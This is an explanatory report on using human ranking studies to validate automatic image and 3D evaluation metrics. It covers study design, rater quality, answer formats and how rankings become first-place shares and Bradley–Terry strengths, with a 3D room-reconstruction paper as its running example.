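# Human ranking studies as a check on automatic evaluation: what first-place shares show and what they miss

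## What a ranking study is and why automatic metrics need one

In a ranking study, people compare the outputs of several *systems*, which can be any models or methods, and put them in order. Researchers run these studies on systems that generate images, text, speech or animation, where there is usually no answer key because many different outputs can be good answers to the same request. An *item* is one prompt or input, together with the outputs the systems made from it. A *rater* is a person who compares those outputs, and a *judgment* is one rater's answer on one item, such as a choice between two outputs or a full ranking of six. Papers usually summarize the judgments as a percentage, most often the share that put a given system first.

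A cheaper alternative to asking people is an *automatic metric*, a score that software computes. A laboratory can run one on thousands of outputs overnight, and again after every change to its system. But the metric's formula may not capture what people see in the outputs, and only a comparison with people's judgments can show whether it does.

### What a metric computes

In *HARMONY*, the running example in this report, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a single picture of a room into a 3D model. To score it, they rendered the model from the original picture's viewpoint and compared the two images using two common metrics.

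Their pixel-based metric, *photometric loss* (PL), is the average squared difference between the red, green and blue values of each pixel in the render and those of the pixel at the same position in the original, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical images score 0. HARMONY's average of 0.053 has a square root of about 0.23, so its colour values are typically off by a little under a quarter of the full range.

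The embedding-based metric, *N-CLIP*, ignores individual pixels. It relies on CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that works as a rough summary of what the image shows. Treat the two lists as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Then

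N-CLIP = 1 − cosine(embedding of the render, embedding of the original),

so lower is again better. The same pair of metrics turns up in *BlenderGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that edit 3D scenes, and in *VETR* (2026), which tests an editing agent on that benchmark.

Both formulas are reasonable, but it is easy to construct cases where each goes wrong. Suppose the original is a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. A render with the same stripes shifted sideways by one pixel gets every pixel wrong by the maximum amount and scores a PL of 1, the worst possible. A blank grey rectangle is off by only 0.5 everywhere and scores 0.25. Most people would call the shifted stripes a near-perfect copy and the grey rectangle a failure. In a picture of a room, PL similarly penalizes a sharp sofa slightly too far to the left more than a blurred one.

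N-CLIP tolerates small shifts much better, but it compares summaries of the images, so it can miss details such as a chair facing the wall. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) tested a relative of CLIP on overhead images altered by increasing amounts. The cosine score stayed flat through moderate changes of contrast, misalignment, copied texture and even inserted objects, although it did respond to blur. Because the network and the type of image were different, the result applies to rooms only by analogy. *BlenderGym* gives a more closely related example. It found that its metrics, including PL and N-CLIP, broadly follow human perception. But when one AI model left a football stuck unnaturally in a basket and another put the ball outside it, the scores did not reflect that the second edit was more sensible.

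Some metrics score an image without comparing it to an original, and these can also disagree with people. UCIQE, a standard metric for underwater photographs, is a fixed formula based on colour and contrast. Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026), in *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, showed 20 raters raw photos paired with edited copies. UCIQE scored the edit higher in 91% of the pairs where most raters rejected it. Tuning an image enhancer to raise that score would steer it towards pictures that people like less.

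### Three jobs for a ranking study

Researchers run most ranking studies to show that people prefer one system to its rivals. The result is a first-place share, which depends on the rivals, the items and the raters. In *PhotoFlow* (2026), which presents an AI agent that takes photographs inside 3D scenes, participants chose the agent's picture as the most attractive more often than any competitor's. The 95% interval for its share was 27.1% to 35.6%, and *PhotoFlow* acknowledges that this is not an overwhelming preference.

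Testing a metric is a different task, because the metric's judgments are now checked against the raters'. *System-level agreement* is how well a metric's ordering of whole systems matches the human ordering. *Item-level agreement* is how often the metric picks the same output as raters on a single item. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), an automatic score ranked six image systems in the same order as people did, except that it swapped the last two. Agreement on single items was much weaker, with one component of the score correlating with human judgment at only 0.348, where 1 would be perfect. In *MIBE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing metrics on pictures that combine several specified people and objects. On images from four generators, the best one agreed with individual human choices 63.6% of the time, compared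 with 50% expected by chance.

*PhotoFlow* tried to use one group of participants both to compare methods and to check an automatic metric, two jobs that need different data. Participants chose among the competing methods, then scored PhotoFlow's own pictures, and the paper correlated these scores with the metric's. Because the scores covered only PhotoFlow's pictures, the correlation can show whether the metric tracks quality within one system's output, but not whether it would rank competing systems correctly.

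Researchers also use human comparisons to build new metrics. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) describes how image scorers such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are usually built. Researchers collect images and people's rankings of them, then train a model to turn a prompt and an image into a single number that predicts the preference. This takes far more judgments than the other two uses. One such collection, HPDv3, holds 1.17 million human comparisons, according to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026). To avoid collecting so many, researchers sometimes replace the raters with a *model judge*, an AI model that compares or scores the outputs. Chen and colleagues had two AI models label about 60,000 training pairs, but used human raters for the 4,020 pairs on which they tested the finished metric.

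A metric trained on one group's opinions tends to look good when tested on that group's opinions, so it matters whether a set of judgments has already been used for training. Singh and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Five underwater metrics scored 0.60 to 0.92 on the data used to train them, but at most 0.31 on data from other laboratories.

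### From handwriting samples to crowdworkers

Measuring quality through comparisons is much older than the systems now evaluated this way. In 1927, Louis Thurstone worked out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to turn judgments that one item is better than another into a scale. His examples included handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose excellence can't be measured physically.

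Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same specimen strikes the same observer as slightly better on one occasion and slightly worse on another. If two specimens are far apart in quality, these fluctuations hardly ever reverse the verdict; if they are close, they reverse it often. The proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen therefore carries information about the distance between the two. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that impressions of every specimen fluctuate independently and by the same amount,

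S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the specimens on the scale and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion. An even split gives x₁₂ = 0 and no distance at all. If 84% of judgments favour the first specimen, x₁₂ is about 1 and the gap is about 1.4 units, one unit being the usual fluctuation of a single impression. A unanimous verdict gives no finite answer: the first specimen is better, but nobody can tell by how much.

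Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges the same pairs many times. He thought it was safe to extend it to a group if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. Researchers can easily forget that condition when they pool raters with different tastes. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952 and now more commonly used for AI systems, applies the same idea with a slightly different curve. It gives each system one strength score and uses two systems' scores to predict how often one beats the other.

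Computer graphics took up human evaluation late. In *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023) found human evaluation in 3 of the 103 papers they counted at SIGGRAPH 2008, the field's main conference. From 2008, researchers began to show that the crowdsourcing website Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, could supply raters for experiments. This made the question "which image is better, A or B?" a routine part of graphics and vision papers.

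Bylinskii and colleagues think it also became an afterthought, and they would prefer no study to a careless one. They suggest that researchers first ask whether a study will reveal anything they could not learn by looking at the images themselves. Reiter (2021), who works on software that writes text, argues that cheap human ratings, like cheap metrics, should be used only if they are known to track a high-quality human evaluation. He points to work on machine translation in which some metrics matched professional translators' assessments better than crowdworkers' ratings did. Human judgments can therefore be less reliable than metrics, and a ranking study needs to be validated before it is used to check them.

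### The HARMONY study

In a study published in September 2026, Sun and colleagues had sixteen unpaid volunteers each rank reconstructions of the same 20 rooms. Ten of the room pictures were photographs and ten were computer-generated. The researchers drew them at random from the scenes in their 300-scene collection for which every system had produced a usable render. For each room, the volunteer saw the input picture beside six reconstructions labeled A to F, one from HARMONY and five from competing systems. The software reshuffled the letters for every volunteer and every room so that nobody could learn which letter belonged to which system.

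Volunteers were told to rank the reconstructions by how well each matched the input "perceptually (geometry, objects, layout, realism)". They had to use every rank from 1 to 6 exactly once. This ruled out ties, so a volunteer who could not tell two reconstructions apart still had to order them.

| System | Top-1 (%) | Top-2 (%) | Mean rank (± standard deviation) | N-CLIP | PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
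| HARMONY | 67.0 | 86.0 | 1.54 ± 0.93 | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| SAM3D* | 13.7 | 39.3 | 3.26 ± 1.60 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| Gen3DSR | 11.3 | 37.3 | 3.34 ± 1.59 | 0.218 | 0.054 |
| CAST | 3.3 | 14.7 | 4.15 ± 1.44 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| 3D-ReGen | 4.0 | 13.7 | 4.34 ± 1.49 | 0.146 | 0.089 |
| VIGA | 0.7 | 9.0 | 4.37 ± 1.23 | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 0.132 | 0.057 |

Top-1 is the *first-place share*, the percentage of judgments that rank a system first, which is called win share or first-choice rate in other papers. Each judgment has exactly one winner, so the column adds up to 100. Top-2 counts first and second places together and adds up to 200. *Mean rank* is a system's average position, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 3.5. The figure after the ± sign is the spread of the individual ranks, not a margin of error for the average.

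The table omits two other summaries of the same rankings. A *case-level win rate* would combine the raters' answers on each room, then count the rooms a system wins. A *pairwise win rate* would break each ranking into two-way comparisons and count how many of those the system wins.

Software computed the scores in the last two columns, using all 300 scenes instead of the volunteers' 20. Lower is better in both. The two metrics can give different results. Gen3DSR is almost level with HARMONY on photometric loss but has the worst N-CLIP of all seven systems. SAM3D has an asterisk because it needs each object's location as input, for which the researchers used HARMONY's own object outlines.

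Volunteers ranked HARMONY first 67.0% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the runner-up and the roughly 17% expected for each system under random ordering. Sun and colleagues conclude that human judges "consistently" find HARMONY's reconstructions more faithful. The lead is large enough that it probably reflects a real preference among these volunteers for these pictures, but broader conclusions need more scrutiny.

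- 67.0% of what? The paper describes Top-1 in one place as a percentage of scenes and in another as a percentage of responses. Sixteen people ranking 20 rooms should also give 320 judgments, but the printed shares fit a total of 300.
- Which systems were in the contest? The metrics cover GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and place it second on N-CLIP and third on photometric loss. The volunteers never ranked it, so the 67.0% is a share of a contest without one of the strongest rivals.
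- Do the 20 rooms stand in for the other 280? A room on which any one system failed to produce a render could not enter the study.
- Who were the volunteers, and how far did they agree? The paper describes them only as uncompensated, and it gives no figure for *inter-rater agreement*, which is how far different raters give the same answer to the same item, corrected for chance.
- What did they think they were judging? The instructions promised "20 real room photos", although half were synthetic, and folded geometry, objects, layout and realism into one ranking. A first place does not reveal which of the four earned it.
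- How far could the number move with other volunteers or other rooms? The 67.0% comes without an interval.
- Is the winner any good? A ranking is relative, and the best of six poor reconstructions still comes first.

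## Designing the study: the question, the items, the raters and the answer format

Most of the doubts about HARMONY's 67.0% come from decisions that Sun and colleagues made before collecting any responses. Anyone who runs a ranking study has to decide what to ask, which items and competitors to show, whom to ask and what form the answers should take. Each decision can change a first-place share, sometimes by more than the gap between two systems.

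Papers seldom explain these choices. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image systems, most of them from computer vision conferences held between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 had asked people to judge the images. Raters chose the best image in ten of those, ranked several in nine and gave numerical scores in three, with some papers using more than one method. Hardly any discussed whether the method suited the purpose. The systems in the survey are long obsolete, but the HARMONY study, like the surveyed papers, gives no figure for agreement between raters.

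### The question

"Which is better?" is the easiest question to write, and raters can answer it without training, but each rater has to decide what "better" means. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that some people will choose the most attractive image when the researchers wanted the most realistic one. They also warn against asking too narrow a question, such as one about colour defects in faces, when the researchers want to know which image has fewer flaws.

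The choice of criterion can reverse a ranking. Otani and colleagues had crowdworkers score images that four systems generated from 1,000 captions. The crowdworkers rated each image from 1 to 5, separately for fidelity (how much it looks like a real photo) and alignment (how well it matches the caption).

| System | Fidelity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 |
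| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 |

Stable Diffusion came first on both realism and accuracy, but the order of the other three was reversed between the two. If the raters had answered a single question about quality, second place would have depended on how they weighed realism against accuracy.

Asking about each criterion separately also shows what an overall verdict is based on. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that repaint a photograph in the style of a given painting. For each pair of results, raters chose which looked more like an ideal combination of content and style, which captured the style better and which preserved the content better. The researchers did not ask which picture was more appealing, because people might just choose the colours they like.

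In 18,747 cases, raters chose different pictures for style and content. Their overall choice matched their style choice in 80.3% of these cases. The system USO ranked first for content but near the bottom overall. If the researchers had asked only the overall question, they would have learned that USO did badly but not that it was the best at preserving the photograph.

HARMONY asked raters for a single ranking on four criteria, so its results can't be broken down by criterion. Asking a separate question for each criterion would allow this, but it takes raters longer, and a rater who has just chosen a picture on one criterion may lean towards it on the next. For a study with a small budget, it is better to ask a single question about one named criterion than to combine four in the same question.

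The wording of the answers can also affect how much raters agree. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues used 200 pictures with captions, half of them real photos and half generated by Stable Diffusion. They compared a questionnaire that had the usual vague labels on a five-point scale with one that had specific labels, such as one for a picture with "a few minor discrepancies" from its caption. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. With the specific labels, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity.

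Clearer labels may not be the only reason agreement rose. The fidelity question also changed, from one about general quality to one about whether the picture looked real or AI-generated, which may be easier to agree on. The raters still disagreed a great deal after the change.

Examples can show raters how to answer when the labels leave a case unclear. The instructions for the same study told raters to judge how well a picture matched its caption by content alone, even if the textures looked odd. They included a picture that had all the right objects, but the cat was not sitting on the keyboard as the caption said, and told raters which answer to give.

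Deng and colleagues went further and required raters to take a short course that used pictures to explain content, style and style transfer. Raters had to answer practice questions correctly before they could continue. Such training helps raters apply the same criterion, but it also teaches them the researchers' definition of success. The results then measure how well the outputs meet that definition, which may differ from what untrained viewers would like. Researchers who want to claim that "people prefer" their system should give raters only light training.

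### The items

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend drawing items at random. Researchers know where their own system does well, so they can favour it without meaning to if they pick 20 examples by hand. The exception is a study that needs particular kinds of item, because a small random sample can easily miss them. If one room in twenty has a mirror, a random sample of 20 rooms has about a 36% chance of containing no mirror.

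A good compromise is to fix the categories first and then draw items at random within each. The overall first-place share then depends on how many items come from each category. HARMONY's benchmark contains 100 synthetic rooms and 200 photographs, but the ranking study used ten of each, so synthetic rooms counted for half of the share instead of a third. If volunteers had ranked HARMONY first on 80% of the synthetic rooms and 54% of the photographs, the study would report 67%, while the benchmark's proportions would give about 63%. If the two figures were swapped, the study would still report 67%, but the benchmark's proportions would give about 71%. Sun and colleagues report only the combined share, so readers cannot reweight it to match the benchmark.

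Some researchers choose all their items deliberately. Deng and colleagues selected 12 artworks that differ in subject, colour and detail, and combined each with six photographs. This gave them a wide range of styles in a set small enough for people to judge, but their averages describe this collection, not style transfer in general. The choice of artworks matters because the systems behaved differently from style to style. Systems that captured the style of abstract paintings better tended to preserve the content worse, while for an ancient Egyptian artwork, systems that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

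The difficulty of the items also affects the result. On the 1,000 captions, which describe ordinary photographs, GLIDE was clearly the worst of the four systems at matching the text. Otani and colleagues repeated the test on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that includes long texts, rare words and misspellings. GLIDE scored 3.41, LAFITE 3.35 and CogView2 3.29, with no statistically significant difference between them. Agreement among raters also fell, from an alpha of 0.41 to 0.13 for fidelity and from 0.48 to 0.19 for alignment. When several systems fail badly on the same prompt, raters struggle to say which failure is worse. A study made up of such prompts, or of prompts so easy that every output is good, will tend to make systems look more equal than they are on ordinary requests.

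HARMONY used only rooms that every system managed to render, because raters can't rank a missing picture. This rule hides how often each system fails. If a rival failed on 20% of rooms and took 30% of first places on the rest, the study would report its share as 30%, but counting failures as losses would lower that to 24% of all rooms. The rule can inflate the share of the researchers' own system in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by automatically ranking failures last, or keep the rule and report each system's failure rate beside its share.

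### The competitors

A system's first-place share can fall when a new competitor enters, even if the system hasn't changed. HARMONY's volunteers never saw GPT-6 Astra's reconstructions. If they had preferred Astra in a quarter of the judgments that HARMONY won, HARMONY's share would have dropped from 67.0% to about 50%. The available measurements do not show how likely that is. Astra was second best on N-CLIP, but on the 100 synthetic rooms for which Sun and colleagues had exact 3D models, its geometry was the least accurate of the seven systems by their main measure.

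Leaving out a competitor can raise another system's share, because the competitor's first places pass to whichever system came second in those judgments. HARMONY finished second in 19.0% of judgments, and SAM3D won 13.7%. Without SAM3D, HARMONY's share could have been anywhere from 67.0% to 80.7%, depending on how often it came second to SAM3D.

Including similar systems can distort first-place shares by splitting the vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer system A to system B, and the researchers add a near copy of B. If the 40% who preferred B split evenly between B and its copy, A's lead over B grows from 60–40 to 60–20. Deng and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping, from 20 candidate systems, those whose pictures looked too much like the others'. They kept ten neural style-transfer systems, ChatGPT and a set of hand-built image filters.

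How the researchers ran the competing systems also matters. CAST, one of HARMONY's competitors, had no official code release, so Sun and colleagues used an unofficial version. They also had to change the default settings of VIGA and 3D-ReGen to run them on the whole benchmark. They disclose these workarounds, which are reasonable. But the 3.3% share in the table is for the unofficial version of CAST, and the original might have done better.

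A strong set of competitors includes the best system available at the time, even if it is a general-purpose model not designed for the task. If researchers can't include that system because of cost or access, they should name it beside the first-place share.

### The raters

Colleagues and friends are the easiest raters to find, and they work for free and often know what to look for. But they may recognize the laboratory's own system, or guess which result the researchers want and give it to them. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that results from such raters can be biased and may not hold for other people. They recommend recruiting people who resemble the eventual users, such as animators to judge animation software.

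A motion-capture study shows how useful it can be to describe the raters properly. In *CAST* (unrelated to the CAST in the HARMONY table), Pang, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a system that animates a character to match the movement in a video. Eighteen people ranked its animations against those of two competitors. Nine worked or studied in computer graphics or vision, six were in other parts of computer science, and three preferred not to say. None chose "Animation/digital media/games", which was also an option on the questionnaire.

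The study therefore shows what a group made up largely of computer scientists thought of the animations. Like most viewers, they can judge whether a movement looks natural, but they are less likely to know how much work an animator would need to clean up the result. That work could matter more to a studio than which clip looks best at first sight.

Experts notice faults that other people miss, but they are expensive and their taste may differ from the public's. The choice of raters depends on the claim being tested. Researchers need people who know both languages well to show that a translation is accurate, but ordinary viewers to show that audiences enjoy a film clip. If a system has to satisfy both experts and the public, researchers should ask both and report each group's first-place share separately, because a pooled figure mostly reflects the larger group.

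Crowdworkers are quick and plentiful, but they vary widely in how carefully they work. Otani and colleagues posted the same task on Amazon Mechanical Turk four times in one day, with different entry requirements each time. Three people scored each of the 200 pictures in every round. All the raters were adults who had agreed to see potentially offensive content. In the table, "experienced" means that they had also completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, and "Masters" are workers whom Amazon has given a special status for good performance.

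| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, plus a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

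A strong work record was a poor guide to the quality of a worker's ratings. Workers selected only for their experience spent the least time and barely agreed with one another. Their scores for real and generated pictures were only 0.97 apart, compared with 1.93 for the Masters. By narrowing this gap, careless raters can make a mediocre system look close to perfect.

The stricter requirements also have problems. Workers can fake their location with a VPN, the skills test made recruitment much slower, and Amazon does not clearly explain how it selects Masters. Each row covers a single round, so some of the difference between the lower three may be luck, but chance is much less likely to explain the contrast with the first row.

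In their main study, Otani and colleagues used Masters, limited each person to 250 tasks so that a few people could not dominate the results, and paid 5 cents per task. At the median time of 18 seconds per task, that comes to about $10 an hour. Pay is part of the design too, since a worker who earns too little per task has a reason to hurry.

### The answer format

A study of k systems has k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 15 for six systems and 66 for twelve. One way to compare answer formats is to count how many of these pairs a single answer puts in order.

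| What the rater does with six systems | Pairs settled, out of 15 | Does it give a first-place share? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two outputs | 1 | No, only a pairwise win rate |
| Picks the best of six | 5 | Yes |
| Picks the top three, in no order | 9 | No |
| Picks the best and the worst | 9 | Yes |
| Ranks all six | 15 | Yes |
| Rates each output, then ranks all six | 15 | Yes, and a score for each output |

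**Two-way choice** is the simplest task. The rater compares two outputs, and both fit on the screen at a good size. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair of six systems on 20 items would take one rater 300 answers, whereas HARMONY's volunteers completed 20 rankings each. Researchers therefore usually give each rater a random selection of pairs.

Deng and colleagues compared twelve systems on 72 combinations of photograph and painting, which gave 4,752 pairs of pictures with the same input. They collected 17,568 votes on these pairs, and each system appeared between 2,735 and 3,052 times.

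They then collected another 17,040 votes on pairs with different inputs to put all 864 pictures on one scale. Raters had to decide, for example, whether one picture resembled its painting more than another picture resembled a different painting, which was harder than comparing pictures with the same input. The researchers had additional raters repeat some of the comparisons and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. When the inputs differed, kappa was 0.515 instead of 0.663 for content, 0.389 instead of 0.547 for style and 0.416 instead of 0.547 overall. A study that only needs to compare systems should show their outputs for the same input.

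**A full ranking** gives the most information per item, but its 15 pairs provide less information than 15 separate answers would, because a rater who misjudges one output may put it on the wrong side of several others. The format also forces each rater to be consistent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they would have preferred C in a direct comparison.

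Asking raters to rank all the outputs records how they order the ones below first place, which a question about only the best output would miss. In the motion-capture study, Pang and colleagues compared their system with TopoCap and with their own reimplementation of an existing system, MCA V2.

| System | First places (%) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAST-L | 63.3 | 1.531 |
| TopoCap | 19.7 | 2.261 |
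| MCA V2 (reimplemented) | 16.9 | 2.208 |

TopoCap has the second-most first places, but MCA V2 has the second-best mean rank. The figures imply that raters put TopoCap last in about 46% of rankings and MCA V2 in about 38%. If the questionnaire had asked only for the best animation, readers would have learned that raters ranked TopoCap first more often than MCA V2, but not that they also ranked it last more often.

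The two runners-up differ by only ten first places out of 360 rankings, so their order is doubtful under either format, while CAST-L wins clearly under both. In HARMONY's table, too, the winner is much more certain than the order of the systems behind it, three of which are almost level at mean ranks between 4.15 and 4.37.

**Picking the top three** is a quick way to narrow down a long list, but it can't identify a winner because it gives a clear favourite the same credit as an output that barely made the top three. **Picking the best and the worst** orders the same number of pairs with two decisions and also produces a first-place share. The outputs in between stay unordered, which is a small loss if the rater could hardly tell them apart. For six or more systems, this format is a good alternative to a full ranking.

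**Ratings** can show whether the winner is any good, which none of the other formats can. Otani and colleagues chose ratings over rankings for this reason. Their raters gave real photographs a fidelity score of 4.49 and Stable Diffusion's images 3.09. A ranking of the four systems would have put Stable Diffusion first without showing how far it fell short of a photograph.

They also argue that rankings make it hard to compare studies over time because the competitors keep changing. That is true, but their pilot shows that ratings have a similar weakness. The same generated pictures scored 3.81 with one group of crowdworkers and 2.65 with another. A score of 3.5 next year would mean little unless the study used the same questions and the same kind of rater. Rankings at least avoid one source of variation, since a harsh rater and a generous one can give the same outputs very different scores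 but still put them in the same order.

Rating each output and then ranking them combines the advantages of both formats but takes more time per item. The ratings should come first, because a rater who has already ranked six outputs may choose scores to match the ranking. A quicker option is to add something of known quality to the ranking, such as a real photograph among the generated ones. If raters nearly always place the photograph first, even the best system still falls short of real photographs.

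The last decision is whether to allow **ties**. A "no difference" option lets raters say when they see none, but they can also use it to avoid thinking, which is why Deng and colleagues left it out. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, raters prefer A in 36, prefer B in 24 and see no difference in 40. If the researchers allow ties, they can report those figures. If they require a choice and raters pick at random when they see no difference, A wins by about 56 to 44. If they allow ties and then discard them, A wins by 60% to 40%.

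All three results correctly describe the same opinions, but only the first shows that people often could not tell the systems apart. A forced choice can pick up a slight preference that raters would not bother to report, so it suits a study that only needs to know which of two close systems is ahead. Researchers who want to know whether users would notice the difference should allow ties and report how many there were.

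### Running the study

The motion-capture study is a good model because Pang and colleagues describe nearly every step. Each of the 18 raters saw the same 20 items. In ten of them, the system animated the character shown in the video, and in the other ten it transferred the movement to a different character. Raters watched the original video above three results labelled A, B and C, and ranked the results from best to worst overall. The instructions mentioned consistency with the original movement, naturalness, and faults such as jitter or body parts passing through each other.

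The clips played silently in a loop. One button started and stopped all three together, and raters could replay them or return to earlier items. Raters had to use each rank once before they could continue. On average, they took 580 seconds to complete the questionnaire, or 29 seconds per item.

Hiding the systems' names prevents raters from favouring the one they think the researchers built. Shuffling positions corrects for raters who keep clicking in the same place. Suppose two systems are equally good, but in 10% of comparisons raters choose the left-hand picture without looking. A system that always appears on the left will win 55% of the time. Shuffling the sides gives each system half of the careless clicks, which brings the result back to 50%. Pang and colleagues shuffled the letters for each item and stored the order in which each rater saw everything, so they can check for such habits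 afterwards.

The software also shuffled the items, but only within each of the two groups of ten. Every rater judged the transfers to a different character second, when they were more practised and perhaps more tired. This does not favour any system, since all three appear in every item, but it would make a difference between the two groups harder to explain. Having half the raters start with the second group would have solved that.

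The protocol describes no attention checks, although the style-transfer study shows how much they can matter. Deng and colleagues mixed in comparisons whose correct answers they had decided beforehand, and a rater passed a check only by answering both the content and the style question correctly. Raters had to pass five of six checks in the part with matching inputs and three of four in the other part. The researchers kept 264 of the 407 submissions.

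The rejected raters spent a median of 4.5 seconds on each question, compared with 8.6 seconds for the others. This is useful evidence because the researchers did not use speed to decide whom to reject.

Including the 143 rejected people could have changed the results considerably. If they had all clicked at random, and careful raters chose one system in 70% of two-way comparisons, including them would have lowered that figure to about 63%. Under the same assumption, a first-place share of 67% in a ranking of six systems would have fallen to about 49%, because a random click has a one-in-six chance of putting any given system first.

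A stricter pass mark excludes more guessers, but it also excludes some honest raters. Someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of answering both questions of a check correctly, so about 5% of guessers would pass at least three checks out of four, and only about 0.5% would pass at least five out of six. A rater who gets each check right 90% of the time would still fail the five-out-of-six rule in about 11% of cases. Checks should therefore be easy for anyone who is paying attention, and, as Bylinskii and colleagues advise, they should look like every other item.

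If the question is purely about taste, no answer is wrong. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest showing some items twice to see whether a rater answers the same way both times. Researchers should not reject a rater for a single change of mind, since people change their minds about nearly equal outputs.

Researchers should also write down the exclusion rule before they look at any shares. With six checks, a pass mark of four, five or six would each leave a different group of raters and perhaps a different result, and someone who has seen all three results can easily justify choosing the most flattering one. Researchers should also report every exclusion. HARMONY's printed shares are missing 20 rankings, exactly as many as one volunteer would produce, but Sun and colleagues describe no exclusions. They may have dropped one person for a good reason, or there may be another explanation.

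A pilot with a few people will expose many of these problems while they are still easy to fix. It can show that raters misunderstand the question, that the pictures are too small, or that a check question meant to have an obvious answer is ambiguous. The pilot's answers should stay out of the final result, because the researchers may have changed the design in response to them.

### What to report

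A reader should be able to repeat the study from its description. The survey by Otani and colleagues included 20 papers with human evaluation, and the numbers in brackets show how many of those 20 reported each detail.

- The exact question (20) and the full instructions (5), with a picture of the screen that raters saw.
- The number of items (18), the collection they came from, how the researchers selected them, and how many they removed because a system failed.
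- The version and settings of every competitor, any help it received, and any strong system that is missing.
- The number of raters (11), how the researchers found them, what relevant experience they had, and whether they knew the researchers.
- Entry requirements (2) and pay (3).
- The number of judgments per item (4) and in total, and whether every rater saw every item.
- The answer format, including the treatment of ties, and what the software shuffled.
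- The attention checks, the exclusion rule and when the researchers fixed it, the number of raters before and after exclusions, and the main result with everyone included.
- A figure for inter-rater agreement (0).
- The individual judgments, with an anonymous number for each rater and the order in which that person saw the outputs, so that other people can recalculate the shares.

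## Turning rankings into shares

Researchers reduce hundreds of rankings to one or two numbers per system, such as HARMONY's first-place share of 67.0%. A different calculation on the same rankings can put the systems in a different order, and papers sometimes use the same name for two different calculations.

### Four summaries of the same rankings

Suppose a study has n judgments, each of which ranks all k systems without ties. The first-place share uses only the top of each ranking:

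first-place share of A = 100 × (judgments that rank A first) ÷ n.

The mean rank uses A's position in every judgment:

mean rank of A = (sum of A's positions) ÷ n.

The pairwise win rate compares A with one rival at a time:

pairwise win rate of A against B = 100 × (judgments that rank A above B) ÷ n.

Averaging this over all k − 1 rivals gives A's average pairwise win rate. Finally, the Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength s and predicts

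chance that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B).

A system with strength 3 should beat a system with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so researchers can set one system's strength to 1 and express the others relative to it. Software searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, the predicted number of wins for each system equals its actual number.

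The mean rank and the average pairwise win rate contain the same information. A system in position r has k − r systems below it, so it wins k − r of its k − 1 comparisons in that ranking. Averaging over all the judgments gives

average pairwise win rate = 100 × (k − mean rank) ÷ (k − 1).

With six systems, a mean rank of 1 becomes 100%, 3.5 becomes 50% and 6 becomes 0%. The percentage is easier to interpret than the mean rank, because a mean rank of 2.2 is good among six systems but poor among three. When every rater ranks every system, Bradley–Terry strengths put the systems in the same order as their mean ranks, because every pair of systems is compared the same number of times.

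For HARMONY, the last two columns below follow from the mean ranks that Sun and colleagues published.

| System | First-place share (%) | Mean rank | Average pairwise win rate (%) | Bradley–Terry strength (VIGA = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONY | 67.0 | 1.54 | 89.2 | 12.7 |
| SAM3D | 13.7 | 3.26 | 54.8 | 2.4 |
| Gen3DSR | 11.3 | 3.34 | 53.2 | 2.2 |
| CAST | 3.3 | 4.15 | 37.0 | 1.2 |
| 3D-ReGen | 4.0 | 4.34 | 33.2 | 1.0 |
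| VIGA | 0.7 | 4.37 | 32.6 | 1.0 |

SAM3D's first-place share is below the 16.7% expected by chance, yet it beats the average rival about 55% of the time. This is possible because HARMONY took two thirds of the first places. The other five systems averaged 6.6%, and SAM3D got more than twice that.

HARMONY also lowers SAM3D's pairwise win rate. HARMONY came first or second in 86.0% of judgments, so SAM3D could have beaten it only in the 13.7% that SAM3D won and the 14.0% in which HARMONY came third or lower. With HARMONY excluded, SAM3D's average win rate against the other four systems must be between 62% and 65%. A reader who saw only SAM3D's first-place share could easily mistake a solid second-best system for a bad one.

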